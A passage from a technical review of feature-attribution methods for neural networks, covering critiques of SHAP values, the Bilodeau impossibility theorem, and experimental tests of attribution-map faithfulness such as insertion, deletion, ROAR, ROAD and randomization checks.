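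When $x_1$ is 1, feature 1 alone fixes the output but scores zero, while feature 2 makes no difference but scores −0.5. Running Verified SHAP on a network that computes this table would confirm both scores. The mismatch can be arbitrarily large. With outputs of 601, −199, 1 and 1, for example, feature 1 still scores zero and feature 2 scores −100.

### Relevance in the logical sense

These scores fail a standard from logic, which Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) applied to SHAP in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*. They call a set of features sufficient if holding those features at their actual values keeps the prediction the same whatever values the others take. A sufficient set is minimal if dropping any feature would make it insufficient. A feature is relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

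For the input (1, 1), the only minimal sufficient set is feature 1 alone, so feature 2 is irrelevant. This holds only for that input. At (0, 1), changing either feature changes the output, so both are relevant. An irrelevant feature is also never needed to change a prediction. If changing a group of features can alter the prediction, changing the same group without the irrelevant feature can alter it too.

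One of the paper's examples looks more like something a real model might do. It outputs $x_2$ when $x_1$ is 1, and $x_3$ when $x_1$ is 0. For the input (1, 0, 1), the output is 0. Feature 3 is irrelevant because the output doesn't depend on it while $x_1$ is 1, yet its exact SHAP value is 1/8. For the input (1, 1, 1), feature 1 is relevant but its SHAP value is zero.

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) proves that such cases exist for arbitrarily many features. One of its constructions starts with two yes-or-no functions, A and B, where B outputs 1 whenever A does and sometimes when A doesn't. An added feature acts as a switch, so the model computes A when the switch is 0 and B when it is 1. In the input being explained, the switch is 1 and both functions output 0.

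The switch is irrelevant because any fixed features that guarantee B outputs 0 also guarantee that A outputs 0. But B outputs 1 more often than A, so fixing the switch at 1 raises the average output for some sets of fixed features and never lowers it. The switch therefore has a positive SHAP value.

An irrelevant feature can even have the largest score. Another of their models outputs 1 only if $x_4$ is 1 and exactly two of the other three features are 1. For the input (1, 1, 1, 1) it outputs 0, and holding the first three features at 1 is enough to keep the output at 0. Feature 4 is irrelevant and scores 0.17, while the three relevant features score −0.12 each.

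These proofs don't establish how common the problem is. Huang and Marques-Silva give a lower bound on the number of yes-or-no functions for which an irrelevant feature gets a non-zero score. The bound is roughly the square root of the number of all yes-or-no functions, which with four features is about 250 out of 65,536. They call the bound loose, and the true number may be far higher, but a count over all possible functions is little evidence of how common the problem is among the functions that people train.

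Huang and Marques-Silva also compared the SHAP software's rankings with exact rankings, using decision trees trained on six small datasets with six to ten features. The software's ranking was entirely correct for 113 of 3,200 inputs (3.5%), and for about 30% of inputs it put more than eight pairs of features in the wrong order. These errors come from estimation, so an exact algorithm would remove them, but it would not fix the problem in the table, where the scores of 0 and −0.5 are already exact.

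The same mismatch can occur in continuous models, which are closer to neural networks than tables of zeros and ones are. Létoffé and colleagues construct a continuous model of two real-valued features, designed so that its averages match those of the table, and its scores show the same mismatch. The model is also Lipschitz continuous, meaning that there is a limit on how fast its output can change, a property many robustness certificates rely on. They also sketch an extension to models of any desired smoothness.

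### What the score measures instead

These SHAP values are all calculated correctly. In the table they add up to −0.5, the difference between the output of 1 and the average output of 1.5. Someone who knows neither feature expects 1.5. Learning that $x_2$ is 1 lowers that expectation to 0.5, so feature 2 helps account for the difference. Learning that $x_1$ is 1 lowers the expectation by 0.5 if it is learned before $x_2$ and raises it by 0.5 if it is learned after. Feature 1 scores zero because these two effects cancel.

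SHAP values describe how features move the output away from its average, while logical relevance is about which features guarantee the output. The critics reply that SHAP's supporters promised more than this. Huang and Marques-Silva quote an early paper on Shapley explanations, which says that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of zero. But the axiom behind that claim covers only features that never change the value function, whatever other features are present. Feature 2 changes it from 1.5 to 0.5 when it is added to the empty set, so the axiom doesn't require its contribution to be zero.

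Logical relevance also has a weakness, because it doesn't measure how much a feature matters. Suppose a model has 20 yes-or-no features and outputs 1 if feature 1 is 1 or if the other 19 are all 1. When every feature is 1, all 20 are relevant, but feature 2 affects the output in only one of the 524,288 combinations of the other features. If all inputs are equally likely, the SHAP values are about 0.45 for feature 1 and 0.003 for each of the others. Most users would learn more from those values than from a list of 20 relevant features.

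Even so, people do read a zero the way the critics fear. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of eligibility criteria for cancer trials, in which the researchers concluded that criteria with Shapley values close to zero had no effect on the hazard ratio for survival. That may have been true of those trials, but the two-feature table shows that it doesn't follow from the scores.

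Huang and Marques-Silva report that NeurIPS rejected their *Refutation* in 2023. But *Communications of the ACM* accepted an extensively revised version of a shorter paper, *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023), which makes the same argument with a single decision tree.

### Repairing the value function

The critics have since proposed keeping Shapley's formula but replacing the value function, which they blame for the misleading scores (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024, *Towards trustable SHAP scores*). One of their several replacements gives a set of features the value 1 if it is sufficient and 0 if it isn't. In the two-feature table, feature 1 then scores 1 and feature 2 scores 0. The critics prove that under this rule a feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant.

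Unlike relevance, which is yes or no, the repaired score also varies by degree. In the 20-feature model it is 0.95 for feature 1 and about 0.003 for each of the others. But it ignores how far the output moves, so a change from 1 to 4 counts the same as a change from 1 to 601. It can also be much harder to compute than ordinary SHAP values. For some kinds of logical circuit, the ordinary values take polynomial time, while computing the repaired ones is NP-hard. Features with a repaired score of zero are irrelevant, so computing the scores also identifies the irrelevant features, which is already a hard problem for those circuits.

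An alternative that takes less computation replaces the model's output with 1 if the prediction matches the original and 0 if it doesn't, then averages as usual. It works with the existing SHAP software. Létoffé and colleagues tested it on six small decision trees from their earlier work. Ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 of the 112 possible inputs, and the modified version never did. Because the trees were already case studies of the problem, this result doesn't show how often ordinary models are affected.

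The version that takes less computation has no guarantee either. In the model that selects between $x_2$ and $x_3$, for the input (1, 0, 1), the swap exchanges zeros and ones, which changes the score of the irrelevant feature 3 from 1/8 to −1/8.

### Combinations that never occur

Everything so far has assumed that all combinations of features are equally likely. Suppose instead that $x_1$ and $x_2$ always agree in the data, so that only (0, 0) and (1, 1) occur, each half the time. The model is still the one in the first table and the input is still (1, 1). The exact scores now depend on which rule fills in the absent features:

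| Value function | No features | Only feature 1 | Only feature 2 | Both | Score of feature 1 | Score of feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (0, 0) | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Marginal | 2.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Conditional | 2.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.75 | −0.75 |

Including the uniform inputs from before, we now have four different pairs of exact scores for one model and one input. The marginal and conditional rows differ only in how they treat the case where feature 2 is present and feature 1 is absent. The marginal rule sets $x_1$ to 0 half the time, even though $x_2=1$. The conditional rule uses only cases where $x_2=1$, and $x_1$ is also 1 in all of them.

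The baseline and marginal scores depend on the model's output at (0, 1), an input that never occurs. Changing that output to 100 would leave every prediction on real data the same, but the marginal scores would jump to −25.5 and 24. The conditional scores would stay at −0.75 each.

Researchers call such inputs off-manifold because they lie outside the region where real data are found. Training does little to make a network behave sensibly there. With images, nearly every set of patches produces an off-manifold input, because a handwritten digit with 44 of its 64 patches blacked out doesn't look like anything in the training data. An exact SHAP value for a patch is therefore largely an average over the network's responses to pictures it will never receive in use.

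The conditional rule avoids this but can credit features that the model ignores. Take a model that outputs $x_1$, with the same data and the same input. Its marginal scores are 0.5 and 0, but its conditional scores are 0.25 each, because knowing $x_2$ reveals $x_1$. Bilodeau and colleagues cite earlier papers that found the same effect. Sarpong and Commey note that the conditional rule also requires estimates of how the features depend on each other. For 64 patches, that means knowing what the hidden patches probably look like for every possible set of visible ones. A certified conditional score would be exact only relative to that estimate.

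Logical relevance also depends on which feature combinations can occur. If only (0, 0) and (1, 1) can occur, then $x_2=1$ guarantees an output of 1 just as $x_1=1$ does, so feature 2 becomes relevant. Huang and Marques-Silva treat every combination as possible, so their conclusion that feature 2 is irrelevant depends partly on inputs that may never occur.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues ask a question that users care about more directly, which is whether someone who sees only the scores can tell how the model would respond to a change in one feature. Their theorem covers every attribution method with two properties:

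- A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output over the baseline.
- A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. The theorem also requires the baseline to reach beyond the range of changes the user is asking about. Finally, the class of models must be moderately rich, including models that behave in any way of interest near the input and are piecewise linear further away. ReLU networks satisfy this condition unless they are very small.

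The user's question becomes a hypothesis test. For example, a loan applicant wants to know whether a higher credit score would raise the predicted chance of approval. The null hypothesis is that the model's output rises with the credit score, and the alternative is that it falls. The applicant looks at the attribution scores and decides whether to reject the null hypothesis. Specificity is the probability of correctly keeping it, and sensitivity is the probability of correctly rejecting it. Both refer to the worst case over all models with the behaviour in question. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each. The theorem is that no rule based only on the scores can beat such guessing:

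$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1$$

The proof works because the scores depend on the model's behaviour at the baseline, which can be far from the input. Suppose a single feature has the value 0, the baseline is 2, and the user cares about changes of up to 0.5 in either direction. Completeness requires the score to equal $f(0)-f(2)$, so the feature scores exactly zero in any model that outputs zero at both 0 and 2. Three such models can still differ between −0.5 and 0.5, where one rises with the feature, one falls and one is flat, before each follows a straight line back to zero at 2.

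A rule given this zero score must reject the null hypothesis with the same probability $h$ for the rising and falling models. Its specificity is therefore at most $1-h$ and its sensitivity at most $h$, so they sum to at most 1. The same construction works for any other score, since moving $f(2)$ changes the score without changing the model near the input. With many features, the models can depend on this feature alone, and linearity and completeness then give it the same score as before.

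This argument concerns worst cases, so Bilodeau and colleagues also calculate an average case. They consider the models $f(x)=ax^n-x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution and the input at 1, a class far too simple for the theorem to apply. For a range of baselines, any complete and linear score differs in sign from the slope in 25% to 50% of these models.

They then tested trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks per dataset and 20 test examples per network. For ground truth, they moved one feature up and down by as much as 10% of its range and recorded the output. They used each method's attributions for two tasks: inferring which direction raised the output more, and inferring whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad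 (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) sometimes did much better on the tabular data. On images, every method was close to guessing.

The image result is weaker evidence than the tabular one. Its features were single pixels, and few people use an attribution map to find out what a slight change to one pixel would do. The experiment doesn't show how the methods would perform on whole patches. The SHAP values were also estimates, so estimation error may explain part of their failure, although the theorem shows that exact values would have no guarantee either.

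### Testing the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first and then running the model as many times as the task requires. To find out whether a feature has any effect, for example, a user can try random changes to it and watch for a response. This needs some limit $L$ on how fast the output can change, because otherwise the response could hide in an arbitrarily narrow range. For $n$ random changes of up to $\delta$, and a response of at least $\varepsilon$ somewhere in that range, the test has perfect specificity and a sensitivity of

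$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n}$$

With $L=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, five runs of the model give a sensitivity of 92% for one feature. For ten features that can change together, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues say that a sensitivity above 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs. If the number of runs keeps growing at that rate, a 64-pixel watermark would take more than $10^{25}$ runs.

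A more specific question can take far less computation to answer. For example, one extra run of the model shows what happens when the watermark turns black. Bound propagation can cover every possible value of the 64 pixels at once, but its bounds may be too loose to be useful.

The theorem leaves room for several uses of attribution scores. SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both of its axioms, contrary to Sarpong and Commey's summary of it as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. The theorem rules out a guarantee about how the model responds to changes when a user has only the scores for one input and one baseline. It doesn't apply to linear models, where the scores do reveal the response, or to the gradient, which is linear but not complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient is reliable for small enough changes. Someone who only wants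 to divide up the difference between the output and its average can still use SHAP.

The theorem also stops applying if the baseline lies within the range of changes the user cares about. Similarly, in the two-feature table, a user who wants to know what would happen if $x_1$ alone changed can set the baseline to (0, 1), which differs from the input only in that feature. The exact SHAP values are then 1 for feature 1 and 0 for feature 2. Subtracting the model's output on (0, 1) from its output on (1, 1) gives the same answer.

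## How is faithfulness tested on image classifiers?

A theorem about worst cases doesn't show how well a particular method describes a particular image classifier, so researchers also test attribution methods by experiment. These tests are worthwhile because different methods produce substantially different maps. *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper, 2024) compared the maps that popular methods produce for the same 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. The average correlation between two maps of the same photograph was 0.48 for the ResNet-50 network and 0.22 for the ConvNeXt-Tiny network.

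Nobody knows the correct attribution map for an ordinary trained network, so researchers can't score maps by comparing them with it. Some compare them with the outline of the object instead. Nieradzik and colleagues object that a network may rely on the background, which a faithful map would then have to highlight. The remaining options are to change the image, change the network, or set up a case where the researcher knows the answer in advance.

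### Insertion and deletion

The insertion test starts from a black or blurred image and restores the original pixels, highest score first. The deletion test starts from the original image and removes pixels in the same order. After each step, the tester records the probability that the network gives to the class. Write $T_k$ for the $k$ highest-scoring patches out of $K$, $N$ for all the patches, and $p(S)$ for the probability when only the patches in $S$ keep their pixels. The two scores are

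$$\text{Ins}=\frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=0}^{K}p(T_k),\qquad \text{Del}=\frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=0}^{K}p(N\setminus T_k)$$

Each score is the average height of a curve, which papers usually call the area under the curve. A good map should have a low deletion score and a high insertion score, because inserting its top patches quickly restores the class prediction.

Suppose a photograph has four patches, which show the heads and bodies of two dogs. The network gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 if the head and body of at least one dog are visible, and 0.1 otherwise. Two maps put the patches in different orders:

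| Order of the patches | Insertion curve | Insertion score | Deletion curve | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left head, left body, right head, right body | 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.58 |
| Left head, right head, left body, right body | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.42 |

Starting with one whole dog is better for insertion, and starting with both heads is better for deletion. No order can be best for both, because the first two patches would have to belong to the same dog and also to different dogs. The four patches play identical roles, so each has an exact SHAP value of 0.2, a quarter of the 0.8 difference. Because these values are equal, the patch order from a certified SHAP map would depend on chance, and so would both test scores.

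The same conflict appears in trained networks. *EvalAttAI* (2023) tested three types of network and found that the methods with the best deletion results may have the worst insertion results, and vice versa.

Both tests also ignore the sizes of the scores. Li and colleagues compare a map with scores of 1, 2 and 3 to one with scores of 1, 1.1 and 100. Both maps give the same removal order and therefore the same result, although the second gives almost all the importance to one feature.

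Comparing networks is harder still, because the scores depend on how confident each network is. Dividing all the class scores by a constant before the network turns them into probabilities changes no predicted class, but it can shift the whole curve. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) therefore advises against using these scores to compare different models. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, add that neither score constrains what happens inside the network, which a map optimised directly for insertion can exploit.

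### Images unlike the training data

Removing a pixel means replacing it with something else, so both tests, like SHAP, run the network on off-manifold images. The network may respond to a jagged black patch in a photograph as if it were another object. The drop in probability then reflects both the lost evidence and the unnatural look of the image.

Nieradzik and colleagues measured how much this matters. They tested 14 attribution methods on photographs, pictures of pets and chest X-rays, with five convolutional networks for each dataset. They also included two maps that should do badly, random scores and the output of an edge detector that ignores the network. The table gives averages for some of the maps over the 15 combinations of dataset and network. GradCAM weights the coarse internal maps of a late layer by their gradients.

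| Map | Insertion from black (high is good) | Insertion from blur (high is good) | Deletion (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 0.694 | 0.786 | 0.310 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.561 | 0.707 | 0.295 |
| Blur Integrated Gradients | 0.521 | 0.758 | 0.266 |
| Input gradient | 0.371 | 0.638 | 0.293 |
| Edge detector | 0.401 | 0.564 | 0.332 |
| Random | 0.302 | 0.528 | 0.302 |

The random map scores slightly better than GradCAM on deletion, although GradCAM's insertion score from black is more than twice the random map's. The deletion gap of 0.008 is tiny compared with the spread across networks and datasets, but a useful test should separate a working method from noise by a wide margin. Deletion ranked the random map last in only two of the 15 combinations.

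A likely reason is that random deletion scatters black dots across the picture, while GradCAM removes a compact region. *Illuminating Salient Contributions in Neuron Activation with Attribution Equilibrium* (2022) found that scattered noise distorts a network's prediction more than changes within one detailed region do.

The choice of fill can reverse a ranking. SmoothGrad beats Blur Integrated Gradients when insertion starts from a black image but loses when it starts from a blurred copy. Blur Integrated Gradients uses blurred images as its baseline, so a blurred fill probably suits it. These problems extend beyond convolutional networks. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) also tested vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and found that existing perturbation tests often fail to separate real attribution maps from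 random ones.

Nieradzik and colleagues propose a test that barely changes the image. They shift every pixel value by 1 on its scale of 0 to 255, in whichever direction should lower the class probability according to the gradient. Then they undo the changes in the order of the map's scores and record how quickly the probability recovers. The probability rose or held steady in 97% of the steps, compared with 67% for insertion from black. The random map came last and the edge detector second to last in all 15 combinations. SmoothGrad had the highest average score, followed by the plain input gradient.

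The test's design largely determines that winner. For such small changes, restoring a pixel recovers an amount of probability roughly proportional to the size of its gradient, so the best possible order is close to the order of the gradients. The test avoids strange images, but it measures the local kind of faithfulness that Potyka and colleagues defined. GradCAM's lower score is therefore weak evidence about whether it finds the regions whose removal would change the prediction.

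### Comparing the predicted and the actual change

Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses the sizes of the scores as well as their order. Sarpong and Commey define it as the expected squared gap between the change in output that the scores predict and the change that occurs. If $h$ is a random amount subtracted from each feature and $s$ is the list of scores, then

$$\mathrm{INFD}=\mathbb{E}_h\Bigl[\bigl(h^{\top}s-(C(x)-C(x-h))\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

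The scores here are rates per unit of change, so a score that covers a feature's whole contribution, such as a SHAP value, must first be divided by the feature's distance from its baseline.

For example, the earlier model outputs the larger of $a=3$ and $b=1$, with a zero baseline. Deleting $a$ lowers the output by 2, deleting $b$ leaves it unchanged, and deleting both lowers it by 3. The SHAP values of 2.5 and 0.5 predict drops of 2.5, 0.5 and 3. If all three deletions are equally likely, the infidelity is (0.25 + 0.25 + 0)/3, or about 0.17.

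| Method | Delete $a$, $b$ or both | Delete $a$ or $b$ only |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Occlusion | 0.33 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| SHAP | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Best possible scores | 0.11 | 0 |

SHAP is the most faithful of the four methods if the test includes deleting two features at once, but occlusion is perfectly faithful if it doesn't. Any claim of low infidelity therefore needs to include the distribution of input changes used to measure it.

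The best possible scores solve a least-squares problem:

$$s^{*}=\mathbb{E}_h[hh^{\top}]^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}_h\bigl[h\,(C(x)-C(x-h))\bigr]$$

For the three deletions, they give whole contributions of 7/3 and 1/3. Even these leave an error of 0.11, because the effects of deleting $a$ and $b$ are not additive in this model. No attribution method that assigns one number per feature can remove that error.

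If the changes are large, infidelity has the same problem with unrealistic images as deletion. A related test, Sensitivity-N, repeatedly removes $N$ random pixels and correlates the removed pixels' total score with the network's output. Because correlation ignores scale, Sensitivity-N would not detect that a map's scores are all ten times too large, but infidelity would.

### Training a new network on the damaged images

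*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced ROAR, short for remove and retrain, because a network can lose accuracy on damaged images simply because they differ from its training images. The tester removes the highest-scoring pixels from every training and test image, trains a new network on the damaged images, and measures its accuracy. The new network is tested on the same kind of images it was trained on, so a large drop in accuracy suggests that the removed pixels carried information the task needs.

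The test behaved as intended on artificial data whose informative inputs were known. Accuracy held steady until the test had removed 75% of the inputs and started removing the informative ones. The same paper acknowledges that redundant inputs are a problem, because accuracy might not fall until every copy is removed.

The procedure takes a lot of computation. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five levels of removal, with three training runs each. This required training 120 networks, too many for ImageNet, so the comparison used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images in ten classes. Integrated Gradients did poorly, even though it satisfies completeness and other axioms.

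*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) also found that retrained accuracy on CIFAR-10 didn't fall for Integrated Gradients, DeepSHAP or Guided Backpropagation until 70% of the pixels had been removed. But the best-scoring maps were smooth, and smoothing another method's map raised its score to match theirs. When the removed pixels are scattered, their neighbours remain, and a new network can learn to fill the gaps from them. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found a similar, persistent bias towards blurry maps. Blurring a map adds no information about the network, so a higher score after blurring can't mean that the map describes the network better.

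A second problem is that the shape of the removed region can reveal the class. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, imagine a task of deciding whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map marks the object, so the tester blanks out the side it is on, and the new network can classify the image from the position of the blank alone. Accuracy therefore stays high, so the good map gets a bad score.

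They express this with mutual information, MI, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If $x'$ is the filled-in image, $Y$ the class and $M$ the mask that marks the removed pixels, then

$$\mathrm{MI}(x';Y)=\mathrm{MI}(Y;x'\mid M)+\mathrm{MI}(Y;M)-\mathrm{MI}(Y;M\mid x')$$

The test result depends on the left-hand side, but the tester wants to measure $\mathrm{MI}(Y;x'\mid M)$, the information in the pixel values. $\mathrm{MI}(Y;M)$ is the information in the mask's shape. If the fill is one fixed colour, a network can recover the mask from the image, so the last term is zero and $\mathrm{MI}(Y;M)$ is added in full to the left-hand side. Rong and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 masks alone, and it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

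Li and colleagues produced the effect deliberately. They blanked out the centre of every CIFAR-10 image and trained a new network, which reached an accuracy of 0.66. They then also blanked out a small region at the edge, whose position depended on the class. Accuracy rose to 0.88, although the objects were still missing.

### A cheaper version with a better fill

Rong and colleagues' remedy is ROAD (remove and debias), which fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours. The four direct neighbours each have a weight of 1/6, and the four diagonal ones 1/12. If the direct neighbours have values of 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, and the diagonal ones 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, the fill is 2.4/6 + 2.4/12 = 0.6. Where neighbours are also missing, ROAD solves for all the unknown pixels together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't easily detect the averages.

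This change of fill made the rankings depend less on the order in which pixels were removed. Rong and colleagues compared eight methods, removing either the most important or the least important pixels first. With a fixed colour and retraining, the two orders produced unrelated rankings (rank correlation −0.01). Among four variants of Integrated Gradients, the SmoothGrad version came last under one order and first under the other. With the averaged fill, the correlation rose to 0.61 and the SmoothGrad version came first under both orders.

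Retraining also made much less difference with the new fill. Rankings with and without retraining had correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two orders, compared with 0.15 and 0.09 for the fixed colour. ROAD therefore skips retraining, and this cut the time to test one method from 3,903 seconds to 33.

Two orders can agree without either ranking being right, and the two-dog photograph shows that perfect agreement isn't desirable. Rong and colleagues similarly concede that a method may be especially good at finding irrelevant pixels. ROAD also keeps the bias towards blurry maps that *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* found in ROAR.

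Another advantage of skipping the retraining is that ROAD tests the network the user wants explained, whereas ROAR measures what a new network can learn from the remaining pixels. If the original network relied only on a watermark and the new one learns to recognise the dogs instead, accuracy will stay high even though the map correctly showed what the original relied on.

### Randomizing the network

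Another test changes the network instead of the image. Adebayo and colleagues proposed it in 2018 because a map that only traces the edges in a picture can look convincing even if it has nothing to do with the network's decision. The tester replaces the network's parameters with random values, one layer at a time from the output backwards, and after each step computes a new map and compares it with the original (*Disentangling Visual Transformers*, 2025). The map should change, since the network has lost what it learned.

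Sarpong and Commey list Guided Backpropagation and a similar method, deconvolution, among the well-known methods that failed the test, while the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients passed. A companion test trains a network on shuffled labels and checks that its maps differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

The result of a randomization test can depend on how the tester measures similarity. A common measure is the cosine, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional. Suppose four patches have scores of 5, 4, 5 and 4 before randomization and 4, 5, 4 and 5 afterwards. The ranking reverses completely, but the cosine is still 80/82, or about 0.98, because all the scores are positive and of similar size.

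*qZACH-ViT* (2026) found this in a vision transformer that produces its own attribution maps. After full randomization, the cosine similarity between the old and new maps was still 0.963, but the overlap between their top 10% of patches had fallen to 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. The paper also notes that cosines stayed close to 1 for two other methods, including RISE, and treats their strong results on perturbation tests with caution.

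*Playing the network backward* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Binder and colleagues that similarity can stay deceptively high when a network is randomized from the output backwards, because structure from the input and the scale of the activations survive the process. The paper therefore drops SSIM, a popular measure of image similarity, and instead compares the ranking of the pixels and the directions of local edges in the maps. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) also notes the test's shortcomings and uses it only as a complementary check.

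*What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) compared its own method's maps before and after randomizing every parameter at once, using 100 ImageNet images. The correlation between the maps was 0.278, the cosine similarity was 0.357, and the overlap between the selected regions was 0.042. These figures are good evidence that the method doesn't just detect edges.

However, a method can easily pass this test without explaining anything. For example, a program could use the network's parameters to seed a random-number generator and output noise as its map. The map would change completely whenever the parameters changed.

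### Cases with a known answer

The ordinary pointing game checks whether the highest-scoring pixel lies inside a box a person drew around the object. Sarpong and Commey point out that this mixes up agreement with people and agreement with the model, since the model may be using something outside the box.

The grid pointing game reduces this problem by joining images of different classes into a mosaic, for example nine images in a 3 by 3 grid. The tester asks for the attribution map of one class and calculates

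$$\text{localization}=\frac{\text{positive attribution in the cell of that class}}{\text{positive attribution in the whole grid}}$$

A map that spreads its positive scores evenly across the mosaic gets 1/9. Background in the right cell counts as correct, so a map isn't penalized for highlighting background that the network uses. But content in other cells can also affect the result. If water in a picture of a ship raises the score for "duck", a faithful map will highlight that water and do worse on the test. The mosaic is also unlike the network's training images. A tester can rule out influence between cells by running the network on each cell separately and combining the results only at the end, but this tests an altered network.

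Testers have more control when they plant a feature in the training data. According to Li and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues (2022) added artificial features to a training set so that a network had to learn from these alone, then checked whether attribution methods found them. The score is the percentage of the attribution that falls on the planted feature.

Li and colleagues showed that a method can do well on such a test without examining the network. They made two versions of CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. One had the class number stamped on each image, and the other had horizontal stripes that encoded the class in binary. They then designed two fake methods, one that assumed square patches and one that averaged scores across horizontal bands. Each did very well on the dataset it was designed for and badly on the other. Under ROAD, the square-patch method was the best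 of the four methods on the stamped images and the worst on ordinary CIFAR-100.

A low score can also be misleading. If the stamp is large, the network may use only one corner of it, and a map that highlights just that corner is more faithful than one that covers the whole stamp.

The FunnyBirds dataset from 2023 replaces stamps with computer-drawn birds built from parts such as beaks, wings and tails. Removing a wing and redrawing the scene shows how much the wing mattered, without leaving a blacked-out patch in the picture. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* pursues the same aim with ordinary images by training the network on images damaged in the same way as the test images. Unlike ROAR, it needs only one model to compare many methods. Its results apply to networks trained this way, which usually doesn't include a user's own network.

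The tests themselves can also be checked when the true importance of the features is known. *AttributionLab* (2023) compared insertion and deletion with this true importance in controlled settings and found limited agreement when the altered inputs were unlike the training data. This is more direct evidence of the fault than a disagreement between two tests, which doesn't show which one is wrong.

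### Two ways for a map to be wrong

A map can highlight irrelevant features or miss relevant ones, and Li and colleagues measure these errors separately. Soundness is the share of the attribution that falls on predictive features. Completeness is the share of the predictive information that lies in features with a nonzero score. If three patches hold 6, 3 and 1 units of predictive information and the map gives only the third a score of zero, completeness is 0.9. This property is different from the completeness axiom, which concerns what the scores add up to.

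To compare the completeness of two attribution maps, researchers remove every feature whose score exceeds a threshold and record the drop in the classifier's accuracy. A larger drop means higher completeness. A map that highlights the whole image would score very well, so completeness is useful only when measured together with soundness.

They tested whether the measures respond to the sizes of scores, using the VGG16 network and ImageNet. They raised some scores in existing maps and removed others, while keeping the order of the features almost the same. Then they measured the distance between the result curves for the original and altered maps. The smallest distance between any two curves averaged 0.503 for completeness and 0.183 for soundness, but only 0.019 for deletion and 0.014 for ROAD. The deletion and ROAD curves barely differed even though the changes to the maps were obvious to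 the eye. This establishes that the new measures, completeness and soundness, are sensitive to score sizes, though a sensitive measure can still give the wrong answer.

None of the real methods compared was best on both completeness and soundness. Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the regions that most influence the output, did well on completeness, while GradCAM did well on soundness. Li and colleagues suggest Extremal Perturbation for medicine, where missing a relevant feature could be harmful. Averaging Integrated Gradients over noisy copies of the image mainly improved soundness, which the deletion and ROAD metrics didn't clearly show.

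Both measures assume that higher accuracy means more predictive information, which Li and colleagues conjecture is true of fully trained networks. The soundness estimate also depends on the order in which features are restored. In the two-dog photograph, using probability instead of accuracy, restoring the left head first changes nothing, and then restoring the left body raises the probability by 0.8. The procedure would class the head as non-predictive, although the network needs both. Li and colleagues add features in batches to reduce this error, but batches can't remove it entirely.

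### Which tests can refute or establish faithfulness?

Tests refute a map's faithfulness most clearly when they leave little room for another explanation. If randomizing a network changes its outputs completely but leaves the map identical, the map doesn't describe what the network learned. If a network demonstrably relies only on a stamp planted in the images, a map that assigns the stamp no importance is wrong about that network. A large infidelity shows that the map's scores don't accurately predict how the network's output changes when the image is altered, provided the user cares about those changes and the altered images are realistic.

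A poor insertion or deletion score is weaker evidence, because it may result from the fill or from using one order when one isn't enough to answer both questions. ROAR is an even weaker test of the original network, because it measures a retrained one. These tests are most useful when several fills and both orders of removal give consistent results, and when random maps do clearly worse.

Only infidelity can establish output faithfulness, and only for a stated set of changes. If the infidelity is zero over the whole set, the scores exactly predict how the output responds to each change. A photograph has too many deletions to try them all, so testers rely on samples, which can miss rare failures. Tight limits from bound propagation could in principle cover the deletions that sampling misses.

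None of these tests can establish internal faithfulness. Networks P and Q compute the larger of two numbers in different ways but give the same outputs for every altered input, so any given map gets the same insertion, deletion and infidelity results on both.

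## Does a map that is certified stable show what the model uses?

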